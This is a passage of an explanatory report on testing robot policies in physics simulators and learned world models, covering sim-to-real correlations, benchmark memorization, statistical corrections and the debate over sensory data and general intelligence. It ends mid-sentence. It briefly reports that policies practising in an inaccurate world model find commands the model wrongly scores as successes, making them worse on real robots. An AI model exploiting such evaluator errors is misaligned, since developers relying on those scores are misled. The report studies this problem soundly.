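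X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) examines which tasks are difficult for a given policy. The company trained one policy on real demonstrations and tested it on eight tasks, both on a real two-armed robot and in a carefully matched simulator. The correlations between simulated and real scores are therefore across tasks, so they would not help anyone choose between two policies.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 on five general tasks, such as sorting blocks by colour and putting fruit in a basket. It fell to 0.74 when the company added three tasks that require precision: hanging glasses on a shelf, sliding a ring onto a rod and stacking cups. The company's headline figure of 0.84 covers all eight tasks but is based on a score that includes partial progress.

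Videos of the trials help explain the drop. On the real robot, the policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of trials, usually on the first try. In the simulator it succeeded in 80%, but in one typical trial it needed about ten tries to pick up the spoon. The success rates are still similar because the task allows retries. With the glasses, a failed try could fold their legs and leave them in a position the policy had never seen. The policy succeeded in 70% of real trials with the glasses but in none of the simulated ones.

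A success rate can therefore hide a large reality gap when failures are easy to undo. A small simulator error can also cause a large error in the score if one slip ends the trial. In this case the simulated score was too low, and a developer who relied on it would have discarded a policy that worked.

### Safety violations

A household robot should also reach its goal without breaking anything. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote safety rules for 200 simulated household tasks. For example, the robot must not topple the surrounding dishes when it reaches for a cup, or lift a jar before closing the lid. Software checks the rules at every step. Depending on the trained policy, the robot broke a rule in 6% to 21% of the trials in which it completed its task.

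They then ran three policies on a real arm in four settings matched to the simulator, with 30 simulated and 30 real trials per policy in each setting. Across the 12 combinations of policy and setting, simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 for success and 0.88 for success without a violation. By the second measure, the simulated and real rankings of the three policies matched in all four settings.

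The correlation between simulated and real violation rates was 0.09, so the simulated rate barely predicted the real one. In six comparisons, one policy broke the rules more often than another in simulation, but the same policy did worse on the real robot in only two of them. The same kinds of accident did occur in both settings. For example, one policy knocked over an object and then opened the drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. Simulators may therefore be useful for finding out what can go wrong, but poor at measuring how often it will.

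The near-zero correlation has several possible causes apart from bad physics. A person judged violations on the real robot, while software judged them in the simulator, and the scenes matched only approximately. Chance also has a larger effect on rates that are low and close together. Let σ² be the true variance between the 12 rates, and v the variance that chance adds to each measured rate. Even a perfect simulator would then produce an average correlation of only about

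σ² / (σ² + v)

Suppose that success rates typically differ from a 50% average by 25 points. With 30 trials each, the formula gives 0.88. If violation rates typically differ from a 10% average by five points, it gives 0.45. These numbers are only illustrative, but 30 trials per policy and setting could hide a good deal of real agreement about violations. Peng and colleagues call their hardware results an initial study for similar reasons. There is little evidence so far that a developer can use a simulator to determine whether a robot breaks a glass less than once in 1,000 attempts.

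### Why rankings hold up better than rates

The table summarizes the correlations.

| Study | Compared scores | r |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Policies, within each of six copied scenes | 0.9 on average |
| Kim and colleagues | Policies, picking up objects | 0.96 |
| X Square Robot | One policy on five general tasks | 0.96 |
| X Square Robot | One policy on all eight tasks | 0.74 |
| Peng and colleagues | Success of three policies in four settings | 0.91 |
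| Peng and colleagues | Safety violations in the same settings | 0.09 |

Many simulator errors affect all policies similarly, so the ranking stays the same. If the simulated gripper is a little too slippery, every policy drops more objects, but policies that aim better still score higher. The ranking can change when only one policy relies on a camera view that the simulator renders poorly.

A policy can also succeed at picking up an object in many ways. It can grasp a mug at several points and try again after a miss, so its success rate depends mostly on whether it recognizes the mug and moves towards it. A violation often depends on a detail of contact, such as whether the gripper's sleeve touches a glass or passes five millimetres from it, and simulators are least reliable at predicting such details.

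The number of policies limits how much confidence these correlations deserve. A common approximation for the 95% interval around a correlation measured on n policies is

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

With a measured r of 0.9, it gives these ranges:

| Number of policies | Plausible range for the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

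Testing five policies isn't enough to distinguish an excellent simulator from a nearly useless one. Jain and colleagues' result is stronger than it looks in the first row, because they found a high correlation in six scenes, but they tested the same policies in all six. Running more trials per policy would make each score more precise, but it wouldn't show how accurately the simulator scores other policies.

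Even a true correlation of 0.9 leaves a lot of uncertainty about small improvements. Suppose that the real success rates of a group of policies have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the simulated rates have the same spread. After a developer has seen a policy's simulated score, its real score is still uncertain by

20 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 8.7 points

If one policy beats another by 20 points in the simulator, the chance that it is also better in the real world is about 93%. If it leads by five points, the chance is only about 64%, however many simulated trials the developer runs. Comparisons between two versions of the same policy may be more reliable, because the simulator's errors are probably similar for both, but the studies above mostly compare different models.

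This limits how much simulation can ease the testing bottleneck that Jang described, because simulated scores are least reliable for the small improvements that take the most real trials to detect. Simulation is more useful at an earlier stage, when a developer with 20 versions of a policy can discard the clearly bad ones in an afternoon and test only the best three or four on real robots.

### Benchmarks that reward memorization

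Unlike the simulations in the studies so far, the most popular benchmarks aren't designed to match the real world, and their scores can be much less informative. Jain and colleagues trained their policies on demonstrations from LIBERO, one of these benchmarks, and ran 4,500 simulated trials for each. Nearly all of the policies scored between 90% and 95%, while on the real robot they ranged from good to bad. With so many trials, the LIBERO scores were precise to within about one point, but they were poor predictors of real performance.

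A policy can score highly on LIBERO without understanding the task, because the test scenes are nearly the same as the training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* found that policies scoring above 90% on the standard test fell to 0% on some altered versions. The policies had learned to associate a movement with a scene, so they still reached for an irrelevant object put in the target's place and moved the same way when the instruction was nonsense.

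*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al.) similarly found that modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Changing the wording of the instruction had little effect because the policies largely ignored it.

The newer benchmarks try to prevent memorization by keeping training and test scenes apart. X Square Robot records its demonstrations in front of a plain green backdrop and tests policies both there and in scenes with new backgrounds, objects and layouts. The best policy completed 53.9% of tasks under familiar conditions and 34.3% under new ones. Its success rate at putting a cup on a plate fell from 90% to zero. The drop shows how much of the first score came from familiarity, but not how the policy would do on a real robot.

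A benchmark can also mislead without any memorization. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet et al., 2023) compared three ways of making a robot find an object, such as a chair, in a home it had never visited. The first was a classical method that builds a map and explores it. The second used the same kind of map but learned where to look. The third was a single neural network that turned camera images directly into movements. In simulation, all three succeeded close to 80% of the time. In six real homes, the classical method stayed at about 80%, the one that learned where to look rose to 90%, and the single network fell from 77% to 23%.

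Methods that nearly tied in the simulator were 67 points apart in real homes. The network failed because real images looked different from simulated ones. The other two methods were largely protected because they first reduced the images to a map of labelled objects, and these maps look much the same for real and simulated homes.

### Combining simulated and real trials

A developer can use a simulator without fully trusting it, by applying a statistical method called control variates to correct the result of many simulated trials with a small number of real ones.

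Suppose a robot's control policy succeeds in 60 of 100 real trials with randomly chosen objects and starting positions. The developer recreates those trials in the simulator, where the policy succeeds in 50. It then succeeds in 45% of 10,000 further simulated trials, with new objects and positions from the same source. The original 100 cases were evidently easier than average, by about five points in the simulator, so the developer lowers the estimate of real performance from 60% to about 55%. This adjustment uses only the difference between the two simulated success rates, so the simulator's ten-point underestimate on the matched trials cancels out.

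In general, let F be the outcomes of n real trials, G the outcomes of the matching simulated trials, and G′ the outcomes of k additional simulated trials. The estimate of the real success rate is

mean(F) − β × mean(G) + β × mean(G′)

where β sets how far the developer trusts the simulator, and was 1 in the example. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best value of β and prove that the variance of the estimate is then

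(Var(F) / n) × (1 − c² × k / (k + n))

where c is the correlation between the outcomes of matching real and simulated trials. The first factor is the variance without a simulator. As k grows, the second factor approaches 1 − c². The reason is that simulated outcomes account for a share c² of the variation between real trials, so the real trials have to average out only the rest. The number of real trials needed for a given precision shrinks by the same factor.

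Without a simulator, comparing policies with success rates of 50% and 55% takes about 1,560 real trials per policy. The table shows how many real trials it takes with unlimited simulated trials, and how often simulated and real outcomes must agree, trial by trial, for a policy that succeeds half the time in both simulation and reality.

| c | Trials in which outcomes agree | Share of real trials still needed | Real trials per policy |
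|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 19% | 296 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 51% | 796 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 1,170 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 99% | 1,544 |

This correlation differs from the r that papers report for policies or tasks. A simulator could give every policy exactly the right success rate even if the starting positions from which a policy succeeds in simulation are unrelated to those from which it succeeds on the real robot. The policy-level r would then be 1, but c would be zero, and the simulated trials would not reduce the number of real trials needed. A developer who put Kim and colleagues' 0.96 into the formula would conclude that 8% of the real trials were enough, and the result would be far less certain than it appeared.

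Measured values of c vary widely. Luo and colleagues had the best results with driving. Their simulator rebuilds a recorded drive, so the simulated car meets the same road and traffic as the real one. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, c was 0.995. With 781 additional simulated drives, 138 real drives gave as precise an average as 807 real drives alone would have. Even with a perfect simulator, the 138 could have been worth no more than 919, the total number of drives, because the average over the simulated drives is itself uncertain.

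The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. The researchers measured how closely it followed commanded speeds in 200 pairs of two-second trials, and c was only 0.07. The policy had learned to walk in simulation and worked on the real robot, so a simulator can be good enough to train a policy and still fail to predict which commands the policy will follow badly. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command raised c to 0.62. But training it took 50 of the 200 trials, and the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%.

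In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each result below used 60 matched pairs.

| Test | c | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task, average of five positions per object | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| π0, one of four positions per object | 0.59 | More than 20% |
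| π0, one of three positions per object | −0.05 | None |

The only difference between the last two rows is that one excludes the fourth position, which was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation. The simulated scores separated the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict differences among the easy ones. Most of the correlation therefore came from one extreme case, as it did with the weak policy C.

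Getting these correlations took considerable effort. Some policies act partly at random, so the researchers used the same random seed in simulation and in the real trials. They also ran each simulated trial from 20 slightly different positions and averaged the results, because a shift of a few millimetres could turn a success into a failure. Repeated real trials from the same position can also have different outcomes, which limits how high c can be for any simulator.

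The savings are smaller than 1 − c² suggests, partly because the method fixes β at 1. If real and simulated outcomes vary by the same amount, the method helps only when c is above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues accept smaller savings to get a margin of error that is valid even with few trials. The standard control-variate method estimates its margin of error from the same small sample, so the margin can be too narrow. In their tests, the standard method's margins missed the true value more often as they added simulated trials, although in that case both the "real" and simulated worlds were versions of one simulator, and c was about 0.97.

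A 25% saving would cut the time needed to compare success rates of 50% and 55% from 260 robot-hours to 195. But someone has to model every object and match the cameras, lighting and table to the real setup, so part of the work moves from running robots to building scenes. This is worthwhile if the developer will reuse the scenes for many policies.

Researchers are now trying to relax the requirement for matched trials. *X4Val* (2026) trains a model to predict real scores from simulated ones without a simulated twin for each real trial. The model can use test results from a region where a vehicle has already driven to reduce uncertainty about its performance in a new region. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) treats estimating real performance as a series of bets on the outcomes of real trials, and uses this method to infer how accurately a real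 arm places objects.

So far, simulation has reduced the number of real trials needed to estimate average performance. Luo and colleagues note that an average can miss rare, dangerous failures and that their method doesn't yet cover them. If a failure happens once in 1,000 trials, a developer who runs 100 real trials has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The developer would then have no real examples of that failure to check the simulator against.

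## Whether learned world models can replace physics simulators

Learned world models replace a simulator's hand-written equations with a neural network. SuperMimic's world model learned from a physics simulator and predicts only how the robot's own body moves. Models for visual tasks learn mainly from real footage and predict what a robot's cameras will show after each command.

### From recordings to a simulated trial

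The training data are recordings of a robot, with an image o_t and a command a_t for each step. In the basic form, a network f receives the last N images and commands and predicts the next image:

ô_t = f(o_{t−N}, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−N}, …, a_{t−1})

Training adjusts the network to reduce ‖ô_t − o_t‖², the squared difference between the predicted image and the recorded one. Nobody has to label the objects or measure their friction.

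Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, train their world model in two stages. One network learns to compress each image into a small grid of numbers and to rebuild the image from it. A second network learns to predict the next grid from the earlier grids and the commands. They add a little noise to the earlier grids during training, because in a simulated trial the network must work from its own imperfect predictions. For each real task, one person spent about six hours recording about 600 short episodes of a robot handling the objects. Training took about 18 hours on one graphics processor.

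A simulated trial in a learned world model starts from a single image. The policy issues a command based on that image, the world model predicts the next image, and the cycle repeats, so the policy sees only generated images after the first. A physics simulator stores the position of every object, so software can check whether a mug is on a plate. Because the world model produces only images, a person or another AI model has to watch the result and decide whether the robot succeeded.

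### What developers gain and lose

The main advantage of learned world models is that a photograph can replace a hand-built scene. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used an image editor to add new objects to pictures of a real table, then ran policies in a version of Google's video generator Veo fine-tuned on robot data. They say that matching a physics simulator's images to reality can take experts months. World models can also learn from footage how soft objects behave. Wang and colleagues simulated a rope going through clips and a pile of small pieces sliding into a tray, without specifying the rope's stiffness or each piece's shape.

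Nothing in a learned world model guarantees that a solid object keeps its shape or continues to exist. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes generated objects that duplicate when a robot grasps them. In one Veo video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling a different one.

Errors also build up, because each predicted image becomes part of the input for the next. The trials in Veo lasted only eight seconds. Wang and colleagues ran their model for more than ten minutes at 15 images a second on a consumer graphics card, but at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels and with a separate model for each task. They compared its predictions with real recordings over only 19.2 seconds, so the longer runs show that the picture stays coherent but not that every object ends up where it would in reality.

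World models also need far more computing power per robot than physics simulators. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model that generates 10.81 images a second on one H100 processor, roughly real time for a robot recorded at ten images a second. At that rate, simulating 4,096 robots in real time would take about 3,800 processors, while a physics simulator can run that many on one. The comparison favours physics simulators because they usually run that many robots without simulating cameras, but a walking policy often doesn't need images.

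A more serious problem is that the models can fail to follow commands that are missing from their training data. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,750 command sequences for a two-armed robot. They ran each sequence in RoboTwin, a physics simulator, to find the correct hand movements, then compared these with the movements in the generated videos. All six models trained on expert demonstrations did worse on commands that no expert had given. In some videos the arm blurred or broke apart, which happened 3 to 7 percentage points more often with these commands. Other videos looked plausible but showed a different movement from the one commanded.

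Training on a wider range of commands cut the error of one world model, DreamDojo, by about a quarter and that of another, Motus, by nearly half. The extra examples came from RoboTwin, a physics simulator, so in this case a simulator improved the world models.

### How well the scores match real robots

Wang and colleagues tested four types of policy on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping a pile. Each policy started from the same 20 positions in the world model and on the real robot. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated on every task, though the simulated scores were slightly too high on every task except pushing. The starting positions came from the range the model had trained on, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar scenes.

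The Gemini Robotics Team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The Veo model ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. The team also tested unfamiliar conditions, and ran more than 1,600 real trials in all. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that having to handle a new object would lower performance the most, and that a coloured cloth in the background would lower it more than extra toys on the table. The model was less useful for comparing policies on new objects, because all the policies did badly on them.

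Researchers can use the same system to look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one generated scene, the team told the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors inside. When the team recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. These tests show that a world model can reveal real hazards, but they don't measure how many it misses.

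DreamDojo reported the highest correlation, 0.995, on a task in which a robot packed fruit into a bag. Gao and colleagues ran versions of one policy from different stages of training in 20 scenes, for about 80 seconds each. PlayWorld reported a correlation of 0.88 from a broader test. Yin and colleagues built 18 policies of two types, with varying amounts and quality of training data, and ran each one 20 times on a real robot. By the usual approximation, the true correlation in PlayWorld's test is probably between 0.69 and 0.95.

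An independent test gave much worse results. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with RoboTwin on 20 tasks, using five policies per task. The best model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.597 with RoboTwin's, and DreamDojo's had one of −0.307. Random variation between runs explains little of this disagreement, because two RoboTwin runs of the same policies had a correlation of 0.942 with each other.

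The two DreamDojo results don't necessarily conflict. DreamDojo's developers had trained it further on recordings of the fruit task, and versions of one policy that range from poor to good are relatively easy to rank. WorldFailBench covers many more tasks, but it scores models against a simulator, so a low score doesn't prove that a model would fail to predict real trials. Still, a developer can't assume that a near-perfect correlation on one task will carry over to others.

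WorldFailBench also tests whether the models can predict when a small change will make a policy fail. In one case, a policy succeeded in all its RoboTwin trials with a bottle at one angle and in none with the bottle rotated 20 degrees further. Four of the seven models predicted that the policy would do better at the new angle, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such changes, the models underestimated the effect in 95% of comparisons, so testing policies in them would make most policies look more robust than they are.

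### Whether training in a world model beats direct training

Wang and colleagues had people record demonstrations by steering a robot inside the world model. They trained some policies on 100 of these demonstrations and others on 100 real ones. The table shows the average scores for three types of policy.

| Policy | Trained on demonstrations from the model | Trained on real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
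| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

The generated data was about as good as real data for two of the policies and noticeably worse for π0.5. Generating it didn't save robot time at this scale, because the model needed about 600 recorded episodes per task. A developer would have to reuse the model for many more demonstrations or tests to save robot time.

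Policies can gain more from a world model through trial and error. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, started with a policy that had learned from real demonstrations and let it practise in a world model. From each starting image, the policy made eight attempts, and GPT-4o watched the generated videos and gave each attempt a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The advantage of an attempt with reward r is

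(r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, they get an advantage of about +1.6 and the six failures get about −0.5, so training makes the successful commands more likely.

The researchers compared this with three alternatives on a real robot arm. One policy trained only on the real demonstrations. Another also practised in SIMPLER, the physics simulator that copies real scenes. A third used successful attempts from the world model as additional demonstrations to imitate.

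| Task | Real demonstrations only | Practice in SIMPLER | Imitating successes from the world model | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 30% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 60% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 10% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 17% | 78% |

A policy trained in a world model has beaten one trained directly on real data, by a wide margin on two tasks. Both relied on nearly the same real robot data. The world model and the policy's underlying network had both trained on the same large collection of recordings from many robots. Training in the world model added GPT-4o's judgments, new starting images and one to two days of computing on four processors. Imitating the successful attempts helped much less, which suggests that the gain came from practice and not just from more examples.

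The evidence covers only four simple tasks, and the original policy almost never succeeded at the two with the largest gains. Practice didn't help with closing a drawer until the researchers trained a policy specifically on the test scene. Its success rate at closing the drawer then rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally got worse at the other tasks. The comparison with SIMPLER is also imperfect because the two methods used different rewards.

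Practising in an inaccurate world model can make a policy worse. Yin and colleagues trained a policy on fewer than ten demonstrations and then let it practise in PlayWorld, which improved its real success rate by up to 65%. When they used a world model trained only on human demonstrations, the policy found commands that the model wrongly showed as successful, and its real success rate fell. Policies can exploit errors in physics simulators in the same way.

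A developer can limit this by running the improved policy on a real robot and using those trials to correct the world model. *VLAW* (2026) repeats this cycle and reports consistent gains on several tasks that involve a lot of contact. The model is accurate on the tasks for which the robot collected new data, but the method has been tested on only five categories of task.

A world model can also help a policy without being used to train it. Gao and colleagues had five versions of a policy propose commands, used DreamDojo to predict the result of each, and had the robot carry out the most promising command. In one group of policies, this raised the success rate by 17% over the best single version.

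### Whether the data shortage only moves

The central objection to world models is that they learn from real recordings, so they may only move the data shortage from training the robot to training the world model. Generated trials, like practice in a physics simulator, can't add facts about the world that the recordings lack. World-Gymnast shows that practice can get more out of existing recordings, but it fails when the starting image is too different from what the model trained on.

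Developers reply that a world model can learn from recordings that are of little use for imitation learning, which needs examples of a robot doing the task well. A world model only has to learn what follows from an action, so it can also learn from a recording of a dropped cup or a video of a person cooking.

DreamDojo is the largest test of the claim about ordinary video. Gao and colleagues trained it on 44,711 hours of video of people's activities, 15 times as much as the largest dataset used for earlier world models. Jang estimates that companies now use at least one million hours of human video, more than 20 times as much as DreamDojo used.

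Videos of people don't come with robot commands, so the developers trained a network to compress the change between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers. Another part of the network had to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and these numbers. Because 32 numbers can hold so little information, they mainly describe how the person moved and can stand in for commands. The developers then trained the world model on a smaller set of robot recordings to teach it the robot's real commands.

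Twelve volunteers compared generated videos of a robot in unfamiliar scenes. They preferred the smaller version of DreamDojo to a model trained without human video in about 63% of comparisons, both for realistic physics and for following commands. The benefit was less clear for movements missing from the robot data, such as patting a toy. Squared pixel error fell by about 10%, but two other measures of image similarity got slightly worse. Human video evidently helps, but it doesn't remove the need for varied robot recordings.

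PlayWorld provides better evidence that failures are useful. One AI model generated a task based on what was on the table, a general-purpose policy attempted it, and the robot kept working this way for up to eight hours without supervision. Yin and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions to make the policy behave less predictably. In 30 hours, the robot produced many missed grasps, slips and collisions.

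With six hours of data each, a model trained on this play and one trained on human demonstrations predicted successful movements about equally well, but the model trained on play had an 18% lower error on missed grasps, by a measure of visual similarity. Its predictions kept improving as its data grew to 30 hours, while more demonstrations brought the other model little further gain. However, a model trained on people's free play with the same robot was the worst at predicting policies' success rates. The data has to be varied and also resemble what policies do.

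World models thus reduce the need for skilled demonstrations, but they require varied robot experience, which is easier to collect because a robot can gather much of it overnight. PlayWorld's 30 hours of data covered only three sets of objects in one laboratory, though its predictions for unfamiliar objects improved as the training data included more kinds of objects. A model for ordinary homes would still need data from robots in many places.

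### Why a diet of successes makes a poor test

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, because developers discard failures or never record them. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a world model trained on such data can learn to largely ignore the robot's commands. If every recording of a hand near a cup ends with the cup in the hand, the model can predict the outcome from the scene alone. It may then show a successful grasp even when the policy opens the gripper too early. The paper calls this optimism bias and reports it across the 12 model configurations tested. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the realism of a model's images was a poor indicator of how well it followed commands.

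The bias hides differences between policies. Suppose that a model shows every real success correctly but also shows a share b of real failures as successes. A policy with a real success rate of p then appears to succeed at a rate of

p + b(1 − p)

| Real success rate | Apparent rate if b = 0.4 | Apparent rate if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 70% | 82% | 94% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 20% | 52% | 84% |

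If evaluation in a world model counts 80% of real failures as successes, policies that actually succeed 50% and 70% of the time will appear to succeed 90% and 94% of the time. Because the gap shrinks from 20 points to four, telling the policies apart takes about 720 trials per policy instead of 90. A high correlation between the measured and real success rates wouldn't reveal this problem.

A developer could easily run the extra trials, but b may also differ between policies. Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and misses the object by a wide margin when it fails, so the model shows only half of its failures as successes. Its apparent success rate is 80%. Another policy succeeds 50% of the time but usually fails by a few millimetres, so the model shows 80% of those failures as successes. Its apparent success rate is 90%, so the developer would choose the worse policy however many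 trials they ran.

Experiments show the same pattern. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two world models overestimated success most for the weakest versions of a policy, which made the versions look closer in performance than they were. The lower success rates in Veo show that other errors can outweigh this bias and make a good policy appear to fail.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured the bias and tried to repair it. They changed the commands in successful demonstrations, for example to loosen the grip or release the object early, and ran the altered commands to see which failed. On 484 failures from one set of simulated tasks, a model with ordinary training scored about 80% as successes. After training on other altered demonstrations, including those that still succeeded, four versions of the model did so for 30% to 43%. With a video model of a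 real arm, the share of failures that looked more like successes fell from 90% to 33%, though this was based on only 30 predictions.

The repair only partly worked. In the version studied most closely, the model scored 38% of real successes as failures, up from 31%. On another set of tasks, it gave nearly everything a low score, so it rarely scored a failure as a success but was useless as a test. The robot also did not get better at the tasks.

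The kind of failure also mattered. With the same number of failures, a model trained on altered demonstrations separated successes from failures far better than one trained on ordinary failed trials. An altered demonstration starts from the same scene as a success and differs only in the commands, so the model can't predict the outcome from the scene alone. This weakens the argument that failures are plentiful, because someone has to produce and check these matched ones. A physics simulator can easily do both for rigid objects. For towels and liquids, which are the strongest reason to use a world model, researchers may have to produce the failures on a real robot.

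## Whether general intelligence needs fast sensors and actuators

Some developers hope world models will lead to human-level AI as well as better robots. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that AI can't reach human-level intelligence through text alone, because text carries too little information about the physical world. If he is right, a lack of rich sensing could hold back AI in general as well as robots, though this depends partly on what counts as general intelligence.

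### Two definitions of general intelligence

One definition of artificial general intelligence covers only cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing a system by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system could pass that test without a camera or a motor. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that physical abilities make a system more general but aren't required.

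Other definitions include physical work. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a test in which a machine enters an unfamiliar kitchen and works out how to make coffee. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 forecast, defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labour. Much of that labour is cooking, building, nursing and driving.

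Physical ability matters under the broader definition, because a machine without hands fails the coffee test however well it reasons. But the machine doesn't necessarily need very fast senses, since most household tasks tolerate a delay of a tenth of a second or more.

LeCun's evidence comes mainly from physical tasks. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he points out that nobody has built a fully self-driving car or a household robot, and that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a cat can do. If general intelligence includes physical work, these failures are direct evidence that AI lacks it. If it covers only cognitive tasks, they are evidence only if whatever AI is missing also makes it worse at thinking. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

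### LeCun's comparison of text and sight

LeCun argues that people learn how the world behaves mostly by watching it and acting in it, which gives them far more information than language does. They use this information to build a mental model that lets them imagine the results of an action before they take it. In his view, a system trained on text would lack most of that information, so its model of the world, and any planning based on it, would be poor.

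Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records a version of the calculation from 2024. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, or word fragments, of two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second. The child has therefore received

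16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or about 58 times as much data as the model. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, gives the assumptions behind the 20 million: two eyes, a million nerve fibres in each optic nerve, and ten bytes a second per fibre.

The multiplication is correct, but ten bytes (80 bits) a second is a generous estimate for each nerve fibre. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the maximum at about 100 bits a second, because each electrical pulse conveys about two bits and particularly strong stimuli can drive the fibres at an average of 50 pulses a second. LeCun's figure therefore assumes that a child's eyes work at about 80% of their maximum during every waking moment. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites recordings from guinea pig retinas that imply a much lower rate for the human eye,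 about ten million bits a second.

The table shows how much the answer depends on this choice.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per second, both eyes | Bytes by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the eyes' cone cells | 3.2 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Maximum capacity of the optic nerves | 200 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| LeCun's estimate in 2024 | 160 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Guinea pig recordings, scaled up | 20 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

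According to The Next Web, LeCun now estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount by sight. His earlier figures gave the child 58 times as much data as the text. Even so, the child took in that much data in four years, while reading the text would take a person about 400,000 years.

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour of video of a blank wall can fill a disk, and random noise carries more bits than any film but contains nothing to learn. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive and considers this an advantage, because a system can learn to predict the missing parts of its input only if the other parts contain clues to them. That is a good reason to train on video, but it also means that comparing raw totals can't show how much useful knowledge text leaves out.

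Better evidence for LeCun is that children learn language from relatively few words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts their exposure at under 100 million words by age 13, while language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Sight could explain the difference, but so could brain structures that evolved over millions of years or the replies children get when they speak.

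An experiment described by Scientific American suggests that sight can help with part of language learning without a huge amount of data. A basic model learned to match words to images from 61 hours of video and sound recorded from a baby's point of view, or about 0.4% of a child's waking hours by age four. Matching words to images is still far from general intelligence.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that human senses gather about 10⁹ bits a second, while the information that governs behaviour amounts to about ten. They work this out for a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five characters per word and one bit per character, the rate is

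2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

A character carries only about one bit because English is predictable. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, but someone who has read "elephan" learns almost nothing from the "t". Expert typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister illustrates ten bits per second with the roughly 1,000 different strings of letters a typist could produce in the next second. Ten yes-or-no choices distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities.

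Slow fingers don't seem to be why people process only about ten bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. One record holder memorized the cube's position, one of about 2⁶⁵, in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed 4.9 bits a second. Ten is only a rough figure, since people read at 28 to 45 bits a second and recognize objects at 30 to 50, but even 50 is far below the billion bits a second that the senses take in.

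At ten bits a second, a child would have used about 72 million bytes by age four, less than a millionth of the text on the internet. Even someone who absorbed information at the rate of a card-memory champion, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than four gigabytes. On this view, the brain discards most of the data LeCun counts.

One objection is that the brain may learn from images without the person noticing. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to suit. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only

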